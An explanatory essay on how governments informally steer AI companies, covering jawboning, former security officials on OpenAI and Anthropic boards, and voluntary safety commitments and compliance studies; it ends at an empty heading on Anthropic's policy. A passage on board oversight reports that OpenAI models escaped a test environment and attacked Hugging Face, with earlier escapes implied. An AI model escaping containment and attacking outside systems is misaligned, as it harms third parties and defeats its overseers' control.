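# Informal state influence over AI companies and its accountability

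## What informal state influence is and why companies comply

In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and most customers had to wait until the broad release on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

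A state uses informal influence when it steers a company by means other than a public rule, a statute or a court order, with or without a threat behind it. The formal means include statutes, which a legislature passes and which bind every company that fits their terms. An agency issues rules under powers that a statute gives it, and in the United States it usually has to publish a draft, take comments and defend the result in court if somebody sues. An agency can also grant a licence, which permits something the law otherwise forbids. A court order is a judge's command to a particular party, normally with reasons and a right of appeal. These formal means ordinarily leave a text that outsiders can read and contest. An official who phones a company may leave no record, and can ask for things he has no power to order.

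Americans use the word "jawboning" for the verbal kind of informal influence, in which officials press a private company to change its conduct through requests, criticism or hints instead of a legal order. The Cato Institute (2022) traces the word to the Second World War, when a federal price office without legislative authority could do little more than scold businesses. Much jawboning is lawful and unremarkable. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, notes that Americans have always regarded a good deal of it as part of holding office, and that public criticism from officials can hold powerful companies accountable.

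### Four things officials do

The mildest form of informal influence is persuasion. An official gives the company information or an argument and lets it decide, as when national security officials advise a newspaper on what a story might reveal. Companies often welcome this. Even *Jawboning Little Tech*, a polemic against jawboning from the venture capital firm a16z, would leave room for officials who know something useful about security threats.

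Officials can also bargain by offering companies something in return, such as a contract or immunity from lawsuits. The trade is not always explicit. The Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* lists two AI cases: the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration secured from AI companies, which were public promises that no law obliged them to make or keep, and the British government's agreement with developers to test models before launch. It is hard to tell what the companies got in return, but it was probably goodwill and some delay in regulation, which is the usual motive in other industries. Álvarez Ugarte's *Ruling by bullying* (2026) collects studies of firms in fields from textiles to hedge funds that adopted "voluntary" schemes so that officials would lose interest in binding ones.

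A government can pressure a company by threatening to penalize it for refusing. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The New Jawboning* (2026) includes among its recent examples the warning letters that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent to Apple and the large credit card networks. The letters suggested that the companies might be engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, but did not order them to do anything.

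Finally, the state can have money or people inside the company. It can buy shares, sometimes a golden share, which is a small holding with special rights such as a board seat or a veto. A former security official can also join the board. Officials then don't have to contact the company, because someone on the board already knows the government's view. Such an appointment is the most ambiguous case, because the company makes it and may simply want the person's expertise or contacts.

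In practice, persuasion and threats are hard to tell apart, mostly because a threat does not have to be explicit. In the 1970s the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, wanted them to keep part of the evening suitable for children. He later testified that he had only been sharing "some thoughts", and Álvarez Ugarte recounts that the broadcasters quickly did what he wanted. Whether he persuaded or threatened them depends less on his words than on his power to help decide who kept a licence.

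### Why a company obeys a request it may refuse

CELE's *Jawboning and lawboning*, an essay from a free-expression research centre in Buenos Aires, describes three ways, drawn from the legal literature, that a government can compel a company to do something it has no authority to demand. Sometimes officials bluff, as when a Rhode Island morality commission with no enforcement powers threatened booksellers with prosecution. Sometimes they use a real power for a purpose it was not meant for, which the essay calls blackmail. For example, Mississippi's attorney general threatened to prosecute Google over matters such as trafficking and pharmaceuticals in order to make it take down copyrighted material. And sometimes there is no identifiable threat, but the company depends on the government in so many ways that it changes its behaviour to stay on good terms. This third explanation, which the essay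 calls domination, probably fits AI companies best, because the government that asks them for favours also buys their models and controls their exports.

Emails released in *Missouri v. Biden*, a lawsuit over official pressure on social media companies during the Covid-19 pandemic, give a rare inside view of how companies respond to it. Álvarez Ugarte reports that after President Biden said in 2021 that the platforms were "killing people", company officials wrote privately of wanting to get back into the White House's good graces. But the Supreme Court found the factual record too thin, and Lakier points to many requests that the platforms turned down.

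A simple rule accounts for both the yielding and the refusing. A company complies when

cost of complying < probability of retaliation × loss if retaliation comes

Suppose officials ask a company to hold back a product for a few weeks, which would cost it $20 million. The company also has a $500 million government contract, over which those officials have some say. Even if nobody mentions the contract, the company has a financial reason to comply if its executives think refusing carries more than a 4% chance of losing it, because 4% of $500 million is $20 million. At 3%, the expected loss from refusing is $15 million and they should refuse, but at 5% it is $25 million and complying is cheaper.

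A judge or journalist who obtained the email would find only a polite request about a delay. The written record would not include the executives' 5% estimate, which may even have been wrong. The officials may never have thought of interfering with the contract, and the company would still have given way.

The cost of complying does a lot of the work, and Lakier has a good pair of cases for it. In 1971 the FCC issued a notice hinting that radio stations could lose their licences over songs that glorified drugs, and some weeks later its staff circulated a list of twenty-two titles. Stations across the country dropped them at once, and some dropped everything by certain artists. A station loses almost nothing by playing a different record, and without a licence it has no business. Steel was another matter. In the early 1960s President Kennedy used the prospect of antitrust investigations and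 lost Pentagon contracts to hold steel prices down. The companies gave way, but in less than a year all of them had raised prices again, because price was most of what they had to compete with. In the invented example, a delay costing $200 million would push the break-even point up to 40%, and few unspoken threats are that believable. (Two episodes do not test a rule, of course. The steel companies may also have judged that the president's attention had moved on, which would be a fall in the probability and not a matter of cost.)

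A company deciding whether to comply weighs only its own losses. A platform that deletes a user's post at an official's request loses very little, while the user may lose a good deal and has no part in the decision. The risk of refusing varies between companies. a16z argues that a startup treats a suggestion as an order because it has no Washington staff to manage the request and a single enforcement action could put it out of business. a16z invests in startups, so the argument is self-interested, but comparing the losses from complying and refusing supports it. The same comparison implies that a large company with a lot of government business has more to lose than its size would suggest.

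The rule leaves out the effect of one concession on later requests. A company that expects complying to invite more requests should count the burden of those too, which is a reason to refuse early and publicly. Sometimes complying does the company no harm or even benefits it, because its executives agree with the officials or wanted the requested delay anyway, so compliance alone is poor evidence of pressure.

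### Where the idea comes from

Scholarship on technology firms begins with that last possibility, a company that is glad to help. *The Invisible Handshake* (Birnhack and Elkin-Koren, 2003) argued against the belief, common in the 1990s, that the internet had made the state irrelevant. In its account, the American government first owned the network, then privatised it and confined itself to setting rules. Meanwhile, private firms such as access providers and search engines became the points through which everyone's activity passed. When the government took a more active role again after the attacks of September 2001, these firms were easy to use because they were far fewer than their users, had street addresses, and kept records. Officials could recruit them by warrant or statute, or with incentives and, where necessary, immunity.

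Birnhack and Elkin-Koren's clearest example is eBay, whose director of law enforcement relations told an audience of investigators that the company would hand over information on request, without a subpoena. No one had coerced eBay, which had its own reasons to want fraudsters caught. They worried that such cooperation took place without judicial oversight, and that constitutional law, which was designed to restrain direct state action, might offer no remedy when the state acts through a willing company.

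Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defended at least one form of informal influence, in which an agency uses warning letters, speeches and private meetings to signal that it may act. He argued that such threats are useful when a technology is new and the facts are unclear. An agency that writes a rule then is likely to fix a guess into law for years, and one that does nothing gives up public oversight when it may matter most. A threat is a middle option and is easy to withdraw. Wu conceded that the case is much weaker in mature industries. His essay predates today's AI models, but AI seems to meet his condition of new technology and unclear facts as well as any industry does.

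In *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, Brito (2014) replied that agencies have options between making an ordinary rule and doing nothing. An agency short of facts can open an inquiry or hold workshops, and American law allows emergency rules. He also reviewed Wu's examples, including a 2004 speech in which the FCC's chairman set out four "Internet Freedoms" that he expected the industry to respect. The agency then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. The company made a "voluntary" payment of $15,000 to end the investigation, without admitting wrongdoing, and courts later held that the FCC lacked the authority to impose requirements of that sort. Brito's account of Madison River is convincing, but he is less convincing on whether formal processes can move quickly enough. By his own account, the FCC opened its formal inquiry three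 years after the speech, and AI companies now release new models within weeks of one another.

The current academic use of the word "jawboning" comes from Bambauer's *Against Jawboning* (2015). He used it for informal enforcement by officials acting at the edge of their authority or outside it. He classified government pressure by how strongly it compels and how clearly the law authorises it, and reserved the term for pressure with much compulsion and little authority, which he considered illegitimate. Álvarez Ugarte objects that this makes jawboning illegitimate by definition. He argues that officials and firms talk before nearly every regulation, and that the same words can be ordinary policy-making in one setting and abuse in another. His broader usage is better for describing what governments do to AI companies, because it allows pressure to be identified without first deciding whether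 it is lawful.

### What accountability would require

If informal influence is sometimes useful and sometimes abusive, outsiders need a way to tell the two apart. Five things make that possible: a known rule, a named decision-maker, stated reasons, a record, and someone able to reverse the decision. A known rule lets a company predict what will prompt officials to approach it, and notice if a competitor gets easier treatment. A legislative committee can question a named official, which it cannot do when a decision is attributed only to "the White House". Stated reasons give critics something to check, and a record keeps all of this from depending on memory. If nobody can reverse the decision, the other four can document a grievance but not remedy it.

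No one would ask for all five before an official briefs a company about foreign hackers. They matter more as a request gets harder to refuse. Wu's defence of threats applies to only one of them. A fast-moving technology may justify having no settled rule, but it does not stop an official from signing a letter and giving reasons.

Informal influence often lacks a public record. Of the 92 events from 2021 that the trial court described in *Missouri v. Biden*, Álvarez Ugarte found that 67 were emails, calls or meetings, out of public view when they happened. Even when officials act under a formal law, a company may not know what the law requires. CELE's essay argues that European officials seldom need to jawbone, because the EU's Digital Services Act imposes such vague duties on large platforms that almost any demand can pass as law.

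By 2026, the Trump administration had rescinded Biden-era AI requirements and opposed new regulation, and Congress was not passing any. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*, published that June, described what developed instead as an "ad hoc system of company-specific interventions, voluntary frameworks and executive actions", with few published standards and little guidance on what officials expected. The system consisted mainly of export controls, voluntary testing and government purchasing. Some of these have a basis in statute, so the informality lay mostly in how officials used them, one company at a time. Axios found that companies had to deal with personalities and politics as much as with policy. The week the article was published, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was still negotiating with the administration over whether it would lift export controls on the company's latest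 models, while competitors tried to work out how to comply with an officially voluntary review framework.

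## Former security officials on company boards and advisory councils

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the largest decisions. Directors act by majority vote, so none can decide alone, but each can ask for internal records, question managers and sit on the committees that do the detailed work. Even a majority can't do much with a decision that employees and investors won't accept. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

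American corporate law requires directors to be loyal to the company and its shareholders, regardless of who proposed them or where they worked before. OpenAI is unusual because it is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter) controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the company take this form in 2025, they required its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. *Not For Private Gain* (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, calls this the most important of twenty concessions.

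OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so a director who voted for something only because an intelligence agency wanted it would breach their duty. A director who voted the same way because they sincerely thought it was good for humanity would be fulfilling that duty, and nobody outside the boardroom could tell which reason was behind the vote.

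An adviser has no vote, no right to see records and no such duty of loyalty. He sees what the company shows him, and the company can stop asking. (In practice an adviser who talks to the chief executive every week may matter more than a director who attends a few meetings a year.)

### How an appointment could carry influence

Personal contacts are the obvious route for informal influence. A former agency head knows whom to call, and officials may find it easier to mention a worry to an old colleague than to write to the company. An agency can use the same contact to warn the company that hackers are targeting it or that a planned product will meet opposition in Washington. A director could also tip off officials about a decision they would dislike while they still had time to object, although doing so without permission would normally breach the director's duty of confidentiality.

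Shared assumptions can give the state influence over an AI company without anyone in government contacting the company. Someone who has spent a career defending against foreign states will probably see them as the main danger there too, and will argue in good faith for more secrecy and closer ties to the Pentagon.

Executives deciding whether to refuse an official's request mostly have to guess how likely retaliation is, and a former official can make a better guess. In the earlier example, complying meant a $20 million delay and refusing put a $500 million contract at risk. Executives who put the risk of losing the contract at 10% would expect to lose $50 million by refusing, so they would comply. If a director who knew the agency told them the risk was nearer 2%, the expected loss would drop to $10 million and they should refuse. A former official on the board may therefore make a company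 less likely to comply, a possibility that critics of these appointments tend to overlook.

### Paul Nakasone at OpenAI

The best-known case is Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Until February 2024 he led both the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, and Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks. He joined OpenAI's board that June. OpenAI (2024) announced that he would help protect its training computers, its customers' data and its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. It also wanted his help working out how AI could detect and respond to cyberattacks on hospitals, schools and banks.

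His first assignment was the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had formed two weeks earlier to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman himself was a member. The timing was also good for the company's public relations. A Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal described the appointment as part of the reshuffle that followed Altman's brief removal, made while OpenAI was trying to quiet criticism of its security practices.

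Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked documents about the agency's surveillance in 2013, objected the next day. "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," he wrote, adding that there was "only one reason" to put an NSA director on a board (Roytburg, 2024). His objection has some force because OpenAI holds the private conversations of so many people. But he was reacting to Nakasone's career, since Nakasone had not yet had time to act as a director. Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a think tank that favours military restraint, argued instead that OpenAI was using public concern about safety to push through an appointment that would make military uses of AI seem normal. It also described Nakasone as one of many senior officers who had moved into private industry.

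Nakasone's position has become more powerful since then because the committee has gained authority. Under the 2025 restructuring, it belongs to the Foundation and can require changes to a model or stop its release. *Our structure* listed him in June 2026 as an independent director, which means he is independent of the company's management and doesn't concern his ties to government. In August, Inside Philanthropy still listed him on both the board and the committee, and also at a national security institute he founded at Vanderbilt University. OpenAI's company board had seven voting directors in June and added two in July. If nobody has left, he has one of nine votes there, and his vote counts for more on the smaller committee.

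### A director who also advises the government

Unlike Nakasone, who had left government before he joined, Paul Christiano still had a government role when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. The Foundation describes him as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models by agreement with their developers. But Financial News (2026), a South Korean outlet, reported that he had left CAISI and still advised a safety office in the same department. Either way, he has one role with the government and another with a company whose models the government tests. He is a non-voting observer on the company's own board.

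The Foundation says that Christiano will recuse himself, in his government role, from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Even without that commitment, a federal conflict-of-interest law (18 U.S.C. § 208) would generally keep a government employee out of matters that affect the finances of an organisation he helps direct. Recusal protects CAISI's tests from his loyalty to OpenAI, but it does little to limit what he brings to OpenAI from the government, such as his knowledge of how its evaluators think and what worries them.

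In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he hoped to strengthen oversight from inside, a reason unrelated to representing an agency. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, well before he worked for the government. If he now argues for delaying a model and CAISI agrees, the most likely reason is that CAISI hired him for views he already had.

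### Advisers and reserve officers

Anthropic has relied more on advisers. In August 2025 it announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, whose founding members included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, Patrick Shanahan, a former acting secretary of defence, and two former senators. The council has no vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more formal power because its trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, elect some of the company's directors. Richard Fontaine, who heads a Washington think tank on defence policy, became a trustee in June 2025. In February 2026 Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board.

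These connections did not keep Anthropic on good terms with the government. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on military use, and in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on its newest models. The government would probably not have needed such forceful measures if former officials had been steering Anthropic on the government's behalf. The former officials also did not protect the company from these measures, if that was what it wanted from them.

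OpenAI made a similar hire in November 2026, when Dan Driscoll became its senior counsellor for national security modernisation two months after he resigned as secretary of the Army. He has no seat on the board. OpenAI says that he will work with allied governments and help its own teams understand what national security institutions need. The second task gives the government a way to make its wishes known inside the company, although any supplier would want to know the same things about a customer.

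OpenAI's commercial motive for hiring Driscoll is easy to see. Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* that, as secretary, Driscoll had moved the Army towards buying commercial software instead of custom-built systems. Gwanhoo Lee, an information technology professor whom Rogelberg interviewed, saw the hire as part of a trend in which OpenAI recruits significant officials to improve its relationship with government and win government business. Driscoll is also unlikely to speak for the current Pentagon, since he left after widely reported clashes with Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. A former official's contacts and opinions date from his time in office and may be of limited use once his rivals are in charge.

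People also move from the companies into the state. In June 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was then advising Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. They were to advise the Army on technology part-time, and the Army said it would keep them away from projects that could benefit their employers.

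A reserve officer takes an oath and has military superiors while on duty, which makes his tie to the state more formal than Nakasone's is now. But he serves only a few weeks a year, and a promise to keep him off certain projects does not stop him from forming a view of what the Army wants and taking it back to his company. The Army could also come to want what its advisers' companies sell. The two appointments show how small this circle is, though no public evidence connects Driscoll's later job with Weil's commission.

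### Rules on work after government

In the United States the main rule is section 207 of title 18, a criminal statute. It forbids former officials to contact the government on someone else's behalf in order to influence it, for a period that depends on their old job and on the subject:

| Who and what | How long the ban lasts |
|---|---|
| Any official, on a specific contract, investigation or case he personally worked on | Permanently |
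| Any official, on such a matter under his responsibility in his last year | Two years |
| Senior officials, including generals, on any official business with their old department | One year |
| Cabinet secretaries, on any official business with their old department or with top officials elsewhere | Two years |

A separate law of 2017 bars the highest-ranking officers from lobbying the Defense Department for two years.

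Under Section 207, a former official may generally take a board seat the day after he leaves government. He may also tell his new colleagues whom to approach and what to say, provided he doesn't make the approach himself. Nakasone joined OpenAI about four months after he gave up his command, and the statute limited only his contacts with government. Driscoll's one-year ban runs until about September 2027, but it does not cover talks with allied governments, which are a particular focus of his job.

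For a period after leaving government, usually two years, former British ministers and senior civil servants are expected to seek advice before accepting outside work. Until the government abolished it in October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments gave this advice. It could recommend conditions and publish them but could not punish anyone who ignored them. The Civil Service Commission took over officials' cases, and the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over those of ministers, who can now be asked to give up their severance pay after a serious breach.

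Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, was one of the old committee's last prominent cases. He became a senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, and the committee advised him not to lobby the British government for either company until two years after he left office. The committee published its advice, so outsiders could read these conditions, whereas comparable information is rarely public in the United States.

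Both countries' rules address the danger that a company will use a former official to sway the state. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, by Dardari (2026) for a Washington watchdog group, treats that as the real problem and describes such hiring as a way to win lax regulation and lucrative contracts. The rules in both countries largely leave out the opposite case, in which a former official brings the state's wishes into the company. A director who did that would answer mostly to the company's own board and shareholders, who might never find out about it.

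### Is there evidence of state control?

Showing that the state controls a company through a director would require some evidence that an agency wanted a particular decision and that the board made it for that reason. In China, the state can use a golden share to put its representative on a company's board. No American agency appointed Nakasone or can remove him, so any claim of state control through him has to be based on what he and his colleagues have done.

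The most useful evidence comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee and testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over the company's departure from its nonprofit origins. *Not For Private Gain* quotes him as saying that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had slowed other releases by requesting more data. He recalled no pushback. The committee therefore has real power, but according to the report, outsiders still don't know when or why it used that power. The report also calls for OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. That contract would be the obvious place to look for influence, since the NSA is part of the Defense Department.

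Neither the quoted testimony nor the report's long list of complaints traces any board decision to an agency's wishes. The critics who have studied this board most closely are more worried about money. They point out, for example, that the two directors added in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The case for state control through directors therefore rests on opportunity. People with the contacts and power to exert such control are in place, but the records that would show whether they do are private.

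A director may also not be a very effective instrument of state influence. The safety committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it has its own staff. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents had taken part, and a week passed before the company realised that its models were responsible. It is unknown whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes. A member who can't count on hearing about such incidents would struggle to steer the company on an agency's behalf. The government can also make requests of the company directly, as the White House did in June 2026 when it wanted GPT-5.6 held back.

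The same incident supports the innocent explanation, that OpenAI wanted Nakasone's expertise. The company said in 2024 that it needed someone who understood serious cyberattacks, and two years later its own models carried one out. AI companies also have to expect foreign intelligence services to try to steal their weights, and few people know how intelligence services work as well as Nakasone, who ran one. The head of security at a large bank could have given ordinary security advice and would have had far fewer contacts in the Pentagon, but would also have known less about how states break into networks. Nakasone gained that knowledge and his contacts in the same job, so his appointment alone can't show which of them OpenAI wanted.

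## Voluntary safety commitments to governments

Unlike a director's conversations with old colleagues, a voluntary commitment leaves a text that anyone can compare with what the company later does. The two most important sets of commitments in AI are those that the White House secured in July 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

### From a meeting to a text

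The White House commitments grew out of a May 2023 meeting at which President Biden told AI executives that they were responsible for the safety of their products. On 21 July, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen companies.

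The companies promised to red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses) and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and mark AI-generated audio and images. They would publish reports on what their models could and could not do, study harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues.

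Some of the commitments required little change from the companies. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) noted that many AI companies already did red-teaming. The July text also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so it excluded everything the companies were already selling. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. The new signatories included Salesforce and Adobe, which were unlikely to build a model more powerful than GPT-4, so the July wording would probably not have applied to any of their models.

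At Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced sixteen signatories, including Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The list later grew to twenty. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework is a policy for identifying and handling severe risks from the company's frontier models, which are about as capable as any that exist at the time. It must set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below those thresholds.

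That is a far stronger promise than anything in the White House text, but each company sets its own thresholds. The phrase "as appropriate" also appears four times in the eight numbered paragraphs, going by the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a database of policy documents. It qualifies the promises to assess risks during training, to consider outside evaluations, to consult the company's home government on thresholds, and to share confidential details with it. Outsiders can test some of the promises much better than others:

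| Promise | Where | Can an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Seoul | Yes |
| Explain whether governments help to assess the risks | Seoul | Yes, though it has no deadline |
| Report safety tests for major new models | White House | Mostly, though it has no deadline |
| Hold back a model whose risks exceed the threshold | Seoul | Only if the company set a measurable threshold |
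| Protect children, "empower" safety teams | White House | Hardly |

### Whether the companies kept their promises

Neither set of commitments assigned anyone to check compliance, so academics and campaigners did it instead. On the day of the White House announcement, PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that the text did not say who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The summits also have no permanent staff to follow up, because each host government supplies its own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a standing secretariat for that reason. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department whether voluntary promises were enough, the department answered that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

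*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest check of the 2023 commitments. The researchers broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, taking the wording from the White House text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insiders who might steal them, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each of the 16 companies. They used only what the company had published by the end of 2024, and a yes required a document as evidence. Their answers matched in 363 of 480 cases, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion, and blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the promises.

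The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's business practices better from the start. If so, the scores partly measure what companies were already doing. The study has no baseline from before July 2023 to separate those existing practices from changes the commitments brought about.

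The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where at least ten of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average score as both 17% and 23%, because Palantir gets no points in the text but full marks in the detailed tables. The higher figure is probably right, since the overall average of 53.3% can be reproduced only by including Palantir's marks.

A zero here is hard to interpret because the study covers only public disclosures. The companies promised to protect their model weights but not to publish how, and a company with excellent security has good reason to keep quiet. Some of the sixteen companies also have few models of their own to protect. But security doesn't require complete silence, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each described some of their precautions.

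Other scores are too generous. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but many companies earned full marks because they made no audio or image models. Without the four questions on marking, the overall average drops to about 47%. Every company also got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because all had joined the same government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could point to an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

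The Seoul promise is easier to check on one point, which is whether a company has published a framework. Twelve of the twenty signatories had done so by the end of 2025. According to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had kept the promise.

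*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the contents of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company could fully keep its Seoul commitments and still score badly, because they do not require the level of risk management expected of a nuclear plant. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

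Their findings about wording are more useful than the scores. Companies write that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, often without making clear who would decide. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, using words like "severe" without saying how severity would be measured. The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model depends on those definitions. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out.

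Better frameworks are clearly possible, since a company that copied the best provision on each point from its competitors would score 54%.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and the model's limits. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent breach of promises Google had made at the White House and at Seoul. Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. It published a short card 22 days after the release and added details of specific safety tests on 28 April.

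Google's head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model went into full production. But TIME reported that Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, signed an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK and published as *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). The signatories accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust". They asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name the government bodies and outside experts who test each model and give the dates of their tests.

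Google replied that it was keeping all its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It said its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models by agreement with their developers. It also told TIME that UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release.

Google can defend the late report because neither text sets a deadline, though a safety report does much less good once hundreds of millions of people have the model. Giving UK AISI late access probably broke no commitment either, since the Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did, and to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The parliamentarians' case is strongest on the promise to "explain how, if at all, external actors" such as governments take part in assessing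 risks. Journalists had asked Google about this in April and got no answer, and the expanded card mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google identified UK AISI and several private testers only in August, under pressure from the letter.

Google was not unusual. OpenAI had also published its safety report for Deep Research, a tool released that February, 22 days late, and xAI still had none for Grok 4. OpenAI declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). PauseAI UK picked Google mainly because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

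### How a promise becomes a legal duty

A company can be legally bound by a promise it made voluntarily. American consumer-protection law forbids deceptive practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as deception if it misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. Facebook settled by accepting an order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so the later penalty depended on the order.

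Safety promises fit this law less well than privacy promises do. People care what happens to their own data, but few choose a chatbot because of how its developer protects the model weights. The FTC would also struggle to prove that a company had failed to do something "as appropriate", and its leaders would have to want to bring the case. The Trump administration left the 2023 commitments in place but had little reason to enforce them.

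A customer can write a company's voluntary safety commitment into a contract. If a government agency requires its supplier to red-team each new model and hand over the results, a supplier that fails to do so can lose the contract or owe damages. Outsiders gain less, since they usually can't enforce the contract and may never see it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which turns the main Seoul promise into law for the companies it covers. A developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The fine is small for companies of this size. If following the framework means a delay that costs $20 million, as in the earlier example, paying a $1 million fine is cheaper,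 so the law has to deter violations mostly through publicity and the threat of a state lawsuit. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

However, the company still writes the framework and can change the promises in it. SB 53 allows major changes as long as the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

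The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary only in that companies choose whether to sign it. The EU's AI Act binds them either way, but signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Signatories have to supply the EU's AI Office with a framework that meets set criteria. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must satisfy the officials by other means. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover, so a company has good reason to sign even if it dislikes the code.

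### How Anthropic rewrote its safety policy

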